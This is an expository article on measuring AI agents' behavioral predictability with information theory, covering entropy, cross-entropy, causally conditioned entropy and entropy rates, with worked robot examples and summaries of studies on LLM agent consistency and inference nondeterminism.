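# Measuring how predictable an AI agent's behavior is with information theory

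## What a predictability score is meant to measure

An AI agent is a system that takes in information, acts, takes in the result and acts again. A warehouse robot acts by moving, and a language model with access to a browser acts by clicking and searching. An agent's predictability is, roughly, how well someone can tell beforehand what it will do. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, offers several ways to measure this predictability.

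The share of correct guesses is an obvious score for predictability, but it depends on what the guesser knows about the agent. For example, suppose two agents carry parcels across a building with two corridors. The fixed agent always takes the left corridor, and the coin agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. A predictability score should put these two far apart. Someone who has watched them for a week guesses the fixed agent's route correctly every time and the coin agent's half the time. But a visitor on her first morning has no reason to favor either corridor, so she has an even chance of guessing either agent's route correctly.

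Three terms help distinguish the causes. An agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen. A *trajectory* is the sequence of actions and observations in one run. The *observer* is the person or system predicting the agent, and a description of the observer has to include what it knows and how much it can compute. One short trajectory is weak evidence of an agent's policy. The coin agent has a one in eight chance of going left on all of three trips, and when it does, it looks just like the fixed agent. The two agents differ in the probabilities their policies give to trajectories.

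### Surprise and its averages

The basic quantity is *surprise*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer had given to what happened. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, an event with probability 1/8 carries three, and a certain event carries none. The logarithm makes surprises add up. Three trips of the coin agent carry one bit each, and the whole run, which has probability 1/8, carries three.

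*Entropy* is the average surprise of an observer who knows the true probabilities p. Each outcome's surprise counts in proportion to how often the outcome occurs:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The coin agent's next turn has an entropy of one bit and the fixed agent's has zero. Most agents fall between the two. For example, suppose a robot has two states, driving and waiting. After a step of driving, it drives again with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. After a step of waiting, it is equally likely to drive or wait. For someone who knows this policy and has just seen the robot drive, the entropy of the next step is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits.

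Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived this formula from three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and give the same total whether a choice happens at once or in two stages, with the later stage weighted by how often it comes up. Shannon proved that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets all three, but he thought the real justification for the definitions would lie in their implications. Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and for n options it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all are equally likely. Shannon wrote that we know the probabilities, but "that is all we know concerning which event will occur." His definition therefore assumes an observer who knows only the probabilities, which matters for any claim that entropy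 belongs to the agent alone.

*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer learns something else, such as the agent's previous step. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that almost always alternates between two places. An observer has about one bit of uncertainty about where the agent is at a random moment, but almost none after learning where it was one step earlier. Shannon showed that extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, although a single observation can. For example, an observer who sees the two-state robot stop has one full bit of uncertainty about its next step, the most possible with two options.

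All of this assumes an observer with the right probabilities. *Cross-entropy* drops that assumption. It is the average surprise of an observer who uses probabilities q while the outcomes follow p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

After the robot drives, an observer who gives equal probability to driving and waiting next has a cross-entropy of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits for someone who knows the policy. An observer who gives driving a probability of 0.99 is overconfident but still does better than the first observer, with 0.68 bits. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because an observer who gives waiting a probability of zero has infinite surprise the first time the robot waits.

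### A floor and a penalty

For any single outcome, log₂(1/q) equals log₂(1/p) plus log₂(p/q). Averaging both sides over the true probabilities gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the observer's extra average surprise from using q in place of p. It is never negative. (The natural logarithm of a number is at most that number minus one, so the average of log(q/p) under p is at most zero, and the divergence is the negative of that average.) It is zero only when the observer's probabilities are exactly right. An observer's average surprise is therefore the sum of a minimum determined by the process and an extra amount due to the observer's own errors.

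*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) states the same result for forecasters who use a declared set of information, such as the last ten observations. The minimum expected loss is then the conditional entropy given that information, and forecasting with anything other than the true conditional distribution adds the penalty to that minimum.

The identity handles the visitor's difficulty:

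| Agent | Observer's belief | Entropy (bits) | Penalty (bits) | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent | Even odds | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin agent | Even odds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-state robot, just after driving | Even odds | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Two-state robot, just after driving | 0.99 on driving | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Coin agent | 0.9 on left | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

An observer who splits her bets evenly between two options is surprised by one bit per step whatever the agent does, so publishing that figure would give all three agents the same score. Watching the fixed agent for a morning reduces the surprise to zero, but no amount of watching the coin agent reduces the average below one bit per step. The last row shows that watching can even make predictions worse, because an observer who mistakes a chance run of lefts for a pattern does worse than one who has seen nothing.

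Splitting a measured surprise into its two parts requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a real agent. Catt makes the same point about forecasting, where the bound is exact in theory but generally out of reach in practice. A real predictor's long-run average surprise cannot fall below the entropy given the information it uses, so a low average shows that the agent is predictable from that information. A high average could mean that the agent is erratic or that the predictor is poor.

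### Intrinsic and realized predictability

The same ambiguity arises in predicting animal populations. *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage, Gross and Kauffman, 2011) uses the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's distinction between *intrinsic predictability*, which the best possible model with the best parameters would achieve, and *realized predictability*, which current models achieve. The difference between them is how much current models could improve. Entropy sets the intrinsic limit, and cross-entropy measures the predictability a given observer realizes.

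*The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series* (Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues, 2019) argues that a predictability score is useful because forecast error alone cannot distinguish a random system from a badly chosen model. The paper illustrates this with a laboratory population of ciliates (single-celled organisms) before testing the idea on 461 time series. It forecasts the ciliate record by three methods. Projecting the past average did worst, and two methods that used the order of the observations did about equally well. All three methods forecast the same record, so the difference in error came from the methods.

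Intrinsic predictability depends on the observer's information but not on the observer's skill. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026) defines it as a property of the data itself, independent of the forecasting model. Catt denies that the limit is a property of the series alone, because it moves whenever the forecaster's information changes. These two views conflict less than they seem to. If an observer sees the coin land before the coin agent sets off, the entropy of the agent's turn falls from one bit to zero, although neither the agent nor the observer's skill has changed. Intrinsic predictability must therefore be defined as the best prediction that any observer with the *stated* information could achieve.

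Some versions of the limit also depend on a model. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) derives its upper bound by having a model forecast a world that the same model simulated, so the bound applies to nature only to the extent that the model describes nature accurately.

Beckage and colleagues warn against equating determinism with high intrinsic predictability. A chaotic system follows exact rules, but tiny errors in measuring its starting point grow exponentially, which is why forecasts of many aspects of the weather fail after about two weeks. Other deterministic systems may be *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn their future state is to compute every step in between. Beckage and colleagues count irreducibility as a limit on intrinsic predictability. They are less settled about chaos, which they describe in one passage as a limit on intrinsic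 predictability. In another, they write that intrinsic predictability "might be high" while only realized predictability is low.

If the rules are deterministic and the observer knows them and the exact starting point, the conditional entropy of every later step is zero, however long the calculation takes. The same irreducible system is therefore perfectly predictable under Shannon's definition and barely predictable under the ecologists'. The two results are consistent because Shannon's definition puts no limit on the observer's computation, whereas the ecologists' requires the observer to finish the prediction before the event.

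### Why not just ask testers?

An evaluator could measure predictability without information theory by showing twenty people recordings of an agent and counting how often they correctly predict its next move. This would measure realized predictability, which is the right quantity for some purposes. For example, if a worker shares a floor with a robot, the low entropy of its behavior doesn't protect her unless she can use it to predict what the robot will do.

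The figure is a weak measure of the agent itself. It changes if the evaluator recruits a panel of engineers instead of students, and it improves as the same people gain practice, even if the agent stays the same. Two laboratories with different panels cannot compare their results. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) notes that large shifts in a system's predictability often accompany changes in the system or its surroundings, as when natural disasters alter how predictably people move about. An evaluator who hoped to use such shifts to detect changes in an agent would want a score that does not also change with the panel.

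Their review also gives a more practical reason for estimating the limit. Building better predictors is worth the effort if the best existing one falls well short of the limit, but largely wasted effort if it is already close, even if its accuracy is low. Without an estimate of the limit, a tester can't tell from a score which case applies.

Some evidence also suggests that human panels are a poor measure of predictability for AI in particular. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and another study in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. If that pattern holds for agents, a predictability score based on a panel could fall from one generation of agents to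 the next simply because the panel understands the newer agents less well. These findings are only partly relevant, however, because they concern whether a system would succeed rather than what it would do.

### Predicting what an agent does and whether it succeeds

AI researchers use "predictability" in both senses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues mean the agent's behavior. They train agents with reinforcement learning and subtract a term for the entropy of the agent's trajectories from the reward, because people and other robots near a machine need to anticipate its movements. They describe the extreme case as an agent that repeats one deterministic trajectory, which an observer can predict without error from past data. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) likewise computes entropies from records of agents' actions, tool use and whole trajectories, and leaves judging results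 to separate, task-specific tests.

Other papers use "predictability" to mean how well an observer can predict a system's success. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for pairs consisting of a language model and an "assessor", a second program that predicts, before the model sees an item, whether the model will get it right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also concerns predicting outcomes, such as performance and safety, and explicitly excludes the system's behavior. The observer can also be the agent itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call an agent predictable when its stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. They call repeatable behavior *consistency*, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same two terms.

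In the corridor example, an agent's route and its success can differ in predictability. Suppose both corridors lead to the goal and neither is ever blocked. The coin agent's route then has an entropy of one bit, while its success has an entropy of zero. Now suppose that cleaners block the left corridor on a random half of days, and that a blocked agent gives up. The fixed agent's route still has an entropy of zero, but its success has an entropy of one bit. Entropy can measure the predictability of either, as long as whoever reports it names the variable.

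The entropy of an agent's actions therefore does not give its probability of success, and this is also true of agents built on language models. A step may have many plausible actions that all work, and an agent can be nearly certain to take a wrong action. The agent's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to success either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

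Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and consistency in 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models. Outcome consistency remained low across all models, and the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Outcome consistency for a task is defined as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. So an agent that solves every task half the time and always reports 50% confidence would, over many runs, score a perfect 1 for calibration and 0 for outcome consistency.

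## Deciding what counts as behavior and what the predictor is told

An evaluator scoring what an agent does, rather than whether it succeeds, must first turn the agent's logs into data that a formula can use. The log of a single run may hold thousands of words, dozens of calls to other programs and every reply the agent received. The evaluator has to decide how finely to sort this material into actions, whether the order of the actions counts, and what the predictor may know besides the agent's earlier actions. Any of these decisions can change a score from zero to several bits, even if the agent stays the same.

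### How finely to sort the actions

An *action alphabet* is the list of distinct actions into which an evaluator sorts behavior before scoring it. So far the two-state robot has had an alphabet of two actions, driving and waiting, and an entropy of 0.47 bits just after a step of driving. Suppose it also picks a slow or a fast speed with equal probability whenever it drives. The entropy is still 0.47 bits if the alphabet lists only driving and waiting, but the same behavior has an entropy of 0.47 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.37 bits if the alphabet lists slow driving, fast driving and waiting. The robot drives again nine times in ten, and its choice of speed then adds one bit of uncertainty.

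The same sum works for any alphabet. If X is the fine description of a step and f(X) is the coarser action that contains it, then

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X))

The last term is never negative, so merging actions cannot raise the entropy. If all actions are merged into one, the entropy is zero for every agent.

An agent built on a language model has several natural alphabets. The model writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a web search or a calendar entry. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates tokens, texts, actions and business results, because a difference of one token can lead to a different action or only to different wording. *DORA Explorer* (2026) applies this distinction to *temperature*, the setting that controls how often a model picks its less probable tokens. A higher temperature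 raises the entropy of each token, but the new text may still produce the same action, so an agent can have high token entropy and zero action entropy.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured three layers of behavior in the same runs. Six language models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to look up a contact's address and send an email, and another was to find a free hour in a calendar. The agents had ten simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

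The coarsest layer is the sequence of tool names. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. This *tool-sequence similarity* averaged 0.87, where 1 means every run used the same tools in the same order. The middle layer is the arguments that an agent gives a tool, such as a date or a search phrase. *Argument consistency*, the share of arguments that two runs have in common at the same step, averaged 0.69. The finest layer is the final text, which was identical in under 5% of cases.

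| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Identical final texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.4% |

The same agents look predictable by their tools and almost wholly unpredictable by their prose. Even the ranking depends on the layer: GPT-4o has the lowest argument consistency and the highest share of identical texts. (The differences between models in argument consistency were small enough to be chance, while those in tool sequences were not.)

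Argument consistency also partly measures the tool sequence. Suppose one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the search but makes the other two calls with the same arguments. Yagubyan compares the runs step by step, so the inbox search is compared with the contact lookup, and the contact lookup with the event creation. The two runs then have an argument consistency of zero and a tool-sequence similarity of 0.67. Misaligned steps may therefore explain some of the difference between 0.87 and 0.69.

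Only the similarity of tool sequences across runs was correlated with success. Overall, 77.1% of runs were correct. The share was 90.2% for combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency had no significant correlation with success (r = 0.12). Part of this pattern follows from how Yagubyan graded the runs. A run that omits a required tool counts as wrong, and the omission also makes it less similar to the other runs. Any argument that fits a broad pattern is accepted, so most variation in wording doesn't affect the grade.

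Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar link in 8,000 runs of question answering. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each and averaged 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. They were right on 82–87% of the questions where they used at most two sequences and on 41–65% of those where they used four or more. Hard questions cause both variation and errors, which explains much of the gap. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between variation and correctness was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents can also be predictably wrong. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it used at most two sequences.

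Token entropy has a weaker record of separating failed runs from successful ones. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) averaged it over whole runs of customer-service tasks, and it scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of Mehta's measures of disagreement between runs scored between 0.62 and 0.78 for the four models, though on different tasks.

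The choice of alphabet should depend on what users need to predict as well as on the link with success. For example, the recipient of an email is an argument, and users have good reason to want it to be predictable. A sensible rule is to merge two actions only if the people who will rely on the score would treat them alike.

The log also limits what can count as behavior, because an evaluator can't separate actions that the log records as the same. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* describes a study-planning agent that ran in two software frameworks, with a different language model in each. The two versions had identical action, tool and trajectory entropies because the shared log format reduced every run to the same five planning stages. The paper warns that these matching entropies are not evidence that the two systems behave identically.

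### Whether the order of actions counts

The same paper contains a clear case of what goes wrong when a score ignores order. One of its synthetic agents follows a fixed path of two steps, and the paper's data include 18 of its runs. Call the steps A and B. The log holds 36 actions, 18 of each kind, so both have a frequency of 1/2. The paper's *action entropy* uses only these frequencies:

−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

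The coin agent would get the same score. The *trajectory entropy* treats each whole run as one outcome. All 18 runs are the sequence AB, so its frequency is 1, its surprise is zero, and the trajectory entropy is zero.

The one bit is the uncertainty of someone who draws one of the 36 actions at random and guesses which kind it is. Someone watching the agent doesn't have this uncertainty, because they know before the first step that A comes next, and after that step that B does.

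Longer routines make the error larger. The study-planning agent went through five different stages in the same order every time, so its action entropy was log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits and its trajectory entropy was zero. A fixed script of 32 different steps would have an action entropy of 5 bits. Measured by action entropy, an agent that follows a fixed script becomes less predictable when a new step is added.

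Ignoring the order of steps also inflates the scores of agents with some real randomness. In the long run the two-state robot spends 5/6 of its steps driving, because at that share it stops as often as it starts again (5/6 × 0.1 = 1/6 × 0.5). The entropy of a step calculated from these frequencies alone is 0.65 bits, but an observer who has just seen the robot drive has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next step. Waits also come in clusters, which can't be seen from the frequencies. One step in six is a wait, but after a wait the chance of another is one in two. Knowing the past never raises entropy on average, so a score that ignores order can overstate the uncertainty per step but cannot understate it.

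Action entropy is per action and trajectory entropy is per run, so comparing them requires dividing the trajectory entropy by the number of steps. For example, an agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of ten steps has an action entropy of 1 bit and a trajectory entropy of 10 bits.

Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably use the same tools in the same order, which seems to conflict with the changes of order that Rabanser and colleagues saw between runs. Both studies measure order with the same edit-distance formula, but Yagubyan compares its stability with that of the tools' arguments, while Rabanser and colleagues compare it with that of the frequencies of actions. Order can be more stable than arguments and less stable than frequencies. Yagubyan's agents also typically made only two or three tool calls, which leaves little to rearrange, whereas some of the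 tasks in the other study required open-ended web research.

### Separating the agent's choices from its surroundings

Agents respond to what they observe, but a list of actions leaves the observations out. The random robot from earlier works in an empty hall and chooses by chance between driving and waiting. A second, responsive robot drives whenever its path is clear and waits whenever a person is in the way. If a clear path stays clear with probability 0.9 and a blocked path clears with probability 0.5, the two robots produce action sequences with exactly the same probabilities, although the responsive robot never chooses at random.

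The chain rule for entropy separates the two sources of uncertainty. Let Oₜ be the observation at step t and Aₜ the action that follows it, and let Oᵗ and Aᵗ stand for all observations and actions up to step t. For a run of n steps,

H(Oⁿ, Aⁿ) = Σ H(Oₜ | Oᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹) + Σ H(Aₜ | Oᵗ, Aᵗ⁻¹)

The observation terms measure uncertainty about the surroundings, given everything that has happened, and the action terms measure uncertainty about the agent's choice once the observer has seen what the agent has seen. Oh and colleagues use the same split for language-model agents and add a term at the start for uncertainty about the task and the user's first request.

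The sum of the action terms is the *causally conditioned entropy* of the actions, written H(Aⁿ‖Oⁿ) in the notation of *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026). The double bar is unrelated to the one in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. "Causally" means that the term for each action uses no later observations. *Entropy-Regularized Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2021) proves that the total entropy of a control system is likewise the sum of two causally conditioned entropies, one for the controls and one for the observations.

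This sum is not the entropy of the action sequence alone, which is

H(Aⁿ) = Σ H(Aₜ | Aᵗ⁻¹)

Here the observer knows the past actions but none of the observations. Seeing the observations can only reduce the average uncertainty, so H(Aⁿ‖Oⁿ) is at most H(Aⁿ). The difference between them is the *directed information* from the observations to the actions, or how many bits of the behavior an observer can predict only by watching the surroundings as well. The robots show how large it can be:

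| Entropy of the next step, just after driving (bits) | Random robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0 | 0.47 |
| Action, for an observer who sees the observation | 0.47 | 0 |
| Observation and action together | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Action, for an observer who sees only past actions | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Only the causally conditioned entropy distinguishes the robots. It measures uncertainty in the agent's own choices and excludes uncertainty about the movements of people in the hall. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. A worker who can see the path ahead of the responsive robot can predict it perfectly, but a scheduler in another building who receives only its drive and wait signals cannot.

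The predictor must not use observations that come after the action it is predicting. Suppose the coin agent's left corridor has blue walls and its right corridor has green ones. The full record of observations shows which way the agent turned, so the ordinary conditional entropy of the turn is zero. The causally conditioned entropy excludes later observations, and it is one bit because the agent tossed its coin before it saw either wall.

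Tsur and colleagues trace the idea to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s. Marko's "free information" is the uncertainty about one partner's next symbol given both partners' past symbols, and he used it to analyze the actions of two interacting monkeys.

Simulated tools can remove the distinction. In Yagubyan's experiment, the same call always produced the same reply. If the alphabet includes the arguments, an observer who knows the task and the calls so far also knows the replies, so the observation terms are zero and all three entropies are equal. With live databases and human customers, the entropies differ again. Lin and colleagues point out that the model cannot estimate this external part of the uncertainty through introspection.

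### Why the score still depends on the environment

Causally conditioned entropy leaves out the environment's randomness, but it still depends on the environment because it averages over situations, and the environment affects how often each one arises. Suppose a robot always drives when its path is clear, and drives or waits with equal probability when someone blocks it. The same policy has a causally conditioned entropy of zero in an empty hall, 0.3 bits per step in a hall where people block 30% of its steps, and one bit per step in a hall where someone always blocks it.

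*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes the "agent channel", which describes how an agent would act under every possible sequence of observations, from the "joint process", which covers only the histories that a particular agent and environment produce together. Recorded runs come from the joint process, so they contain no evidence about how the agent would act in situations that never arose.

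In their main example, an observer predicts an environment that hides a single bit. One action resets the bit at random, another leaves it alone, and each reading of it is noisy. An observer who must be ready for any sequence of actions needs infinitely many possible beliefs about the bit, because an agent could leave it alone for any length of time and each new reading would shift the odds. But if the environment is paired with an agent that never leaves the bit alone for more than two steps in a row, only finitely many of these beliefs occur.

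Agents also influence which situations they meet. If the hesitant robot takes a new route that avoids the crowd, its average score falls, even though it is just as erratic when someone blocks it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the entropy separately for each kind of situation, here zero bits on a clear path and one bit on a blocked one. Unlike the average, which applies only to the building where the evaluator measured it, these figures apply in any building if the robot responds only to whether its path is clear.

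### Knowing the prompt, the temperature or the seed

An agent always sees its prompt, the text that tells it what to do, but an observer may not. Pooling runs from different prompts can inflate the measured entropy. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* reports a trajectory entropy of 1.80 bits for a synthetic planning agent that ran three times on each of six tasks. Three runs of one task can have at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of entropy, so the calculation must have pooled runs of different tasks. The published figure doesn't rule out that the agent followed a fixed plan for each task, in which case someone who knew the task would have no uncertainty about the agent's behavior.

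The exact wording of a request can also matter. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five equivalent ways and found that the wording affected whether many models succeeded. If it also affects their actions, an observer who knows only the gist of a request will predict them less well than one who has read it. But reading a vague request helps less than reading a clear one. On deliberately vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, Yagubyan's agents had an argument consistency of 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks.

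Temperature is different because it is part of the policy, so an evaluator who changes it is scoring a different agent. Suppose a language model steers the two-state robot with one token per step and gives driving a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to one. At temperature 2 the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. At temperature 0.5 the entropy falls to 0.10 bits. If an observer assumes temperature 1 when the robot runs at temperature 2, the agent is unchanged, but the observer's average surprise is 0.81 + 0.13 = 0.94 bits, where the extra 0.13 bits come from using the wrong probabilities.

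A computer makes its "random" choices with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*. Hydari and Iqbal describe a model's output as a random draw from the model's probabilities when the seed isn't given, but as fully determined once the model, its input, the sampling settings, the details of the arithmetic and the state of the random-number formula are all specified. An observer who has all of this, and enough computing power to run the model, has no uncertainty about what the agent will write next. The seed doesn't control the agent's surroundings, so a web page may still change between two runs.

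Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token and the seed should not matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a model given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The most common text appeared 78 times, so the entropy of the texts was at least log₂(1000/78) = 3.7 bits, and with 80 different texts it was at most log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits.

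The variation came from other people's requests, which change the size of the batch that the server processes together. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different token. The entropy is zero for an observer who knows every request on the server and can repeat the calculation, but at least 3.7 bits for a user who sees only her own request. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

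Small differences of this kind can change what an agent does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens and then diverged in their reasoning. They made different first tool calls, and only one solved the task. For another agent, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 moved the median point of divergence from token 5 to token 56, still early in the run.

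Knowing the seed helps even when the arithmetic varies. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had a second computer predict a model's tokens from the same prompt, settings and seed, and over 98% matched exactly. Each prediction started from the text the model had written, so a mismatch did not carry over to later tokens as it would in an independent rerun. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of its server software that removes the batch effect and accepts a seed with each request, so runs above temperature zero are repeatable too. The software runs about 34% slower on average in this mode.

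Whether to assume a known seed depends on who will use the score. An investigator who wants to replay an accident needs the seed. A customer will never see it, so a score of zero that assumes a known seed does not measure how well she can predict the agent.

### What to state alongside a score

A figure such as 0.47 bits has no definite meaning until its publisher states these choices, along with the number of runs behind any estimate and the computing power of the observer:

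| What to state | For the two-state robot's 0.47 bits | What another choice would give |
|---|---|---|
| The action alphabet and what the log records | Driving or waiting | 1.37 bits with two driving speeds |
| Whether order counts, and whether the figure is per action or per run | Per action, given that the robot has just driven | 0.65 bits from frequencies alone |
| Which observations the observer sees | Only the robot's own steps | 0 bits for the responsive robot, if the observer sees its path |
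| The environment and the mix of tasks | One task in an empty hall | 0.3 bits for the hesitant robot with 30% of steps blocked, and 0 bits in an empty hall |
| The prompt, the temperature and whether the observer knows the seed | Known policy at temperature 1, unknown seed | 0.81 bits at temperature 2, or 0 bits with the seed |

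## Computing the entropy rate of a known policy

The two-state robot's next step has an entropy of 0.47 bits if it has just driven and one bit if it has just waited. To score its behavior as a whole, an evaluator can use the *entropy rate*, the uncertainty about the next step that remains for an observer who knows the whole past. An evaluator who knows the policy and how the surroundings respond to it can calculate the rate without recording any runs.

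### From the entropy of a run to a rate per step

Let X₁, X₂, … be the successive steps of a run. The entropy rate is the entropy of the whole run divided by its length, in the limit of very long runs:

h = lim (1/n) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) as n → ∞

By the chain rule, the entropy of the run is the sum of each step's entropy given all the earlier steps. If the statistics of the agent's behavior stay the same over time, these terms never increase, because later steps have more history before them and extra information never raises uncertainty on average. The terms also can't be negative, so they converge to a limit, and their average converges to the same limit. The entropy rate is therefore both the long-run average entropy per step and the long-run uncertainty about the next step given everything before it.

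The calculation is easy for a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. The rest of the past then adds nothing, and the entropy rate is the entropy of each state's next step, weighted by how often the process visits that state:

h = Σ πᵢ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σ Pᵢⱼ log₂ Pᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and πᵢ is the long-run share of steps spent in state i.

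Call the robot's driving state A and its waiting state B. It stays in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.5, and it spends 5/6 of its steps in A. Its entropy rate is

h = 5/6 × 0.47 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.56 bits per step

The frequencies alone gave 0.65 bits. An observer who joins at a random moment has 0.65 bits of uncertainty about the first step, because she hasn't yet seen which state the robot is in, and an average of 0.56 bits about every later one:

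| Steps in the run | Entropy of the run (bits) | Entropy per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 5.67 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 55.84 | 0.56 |

The rate also indicates how many different runs are likely. A long run of n steps almost always has a probability of roughly 2^(−hn), so there are about 2^(hn) such runs. Over 1,000 steps, the robot has about 2^558 likely runs out of 2^1,000 possible ones.

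The formula requires the state to include everything from the past that affects the next step. If the robot's chance of stopping depends on its battery, but the log records only driving and waiting, the log is a *hidden Markov process*. No general finite formula exists for the entropy rate of such a process, so the evaluator has to approximate it numerically.

The entropy rate can also be a misleading average. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin when it is switched on. After heads it follows a fixed script forever, and after tails it tosses the coin again at every step. Its entropy rate is 0.5 bits per step, but each run has a rate of either 0 or 1. The robot doesn't have this problem because it can get from either state to the other, so all of its long runs visit the states in the same proportions.

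### Sampling a policy with readable probabilities

A language model that sees only a fixed window of text is also a Markov chain, whose state is the text in the window. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, it has about 10^4,699 states, too many to list and work out how often each occurs. But an evaluator can run the model many times, which samples the states in proportion to how often they occur. Before choosing each token, the software calculates a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can estimate the entropy per token in two ways.

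An evaluator can estimate the entropy rate by averaging the surprise of the tokens the model actually chose, or by calculating the entropy of the full list of next-token probabilities at each point in the text and averaging those entropies. Both estimates have the right expected value, but averaging entropies is usually less noisy. After the two-state robot drives, for example, the surprise of its next step is 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits otherwise, whereas the entropy is always 0.47 bits. To estimate the robot's entropy rate with a standard error of 0.01 bits, an evaluator would need a run of about 12,700 steps when averaging surprises and about 900 when averaging entropies.

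Experiments with language models show similar savings. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the full lists to estimate how uncertain a model is about its next several tokens, and reports very low variance with only two to four sampled continuations. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods for entropy and several related quantities. Using the full lists gave lower variance in every configuration tested. In the best case, the other method would need 17 times as many samples to match it.

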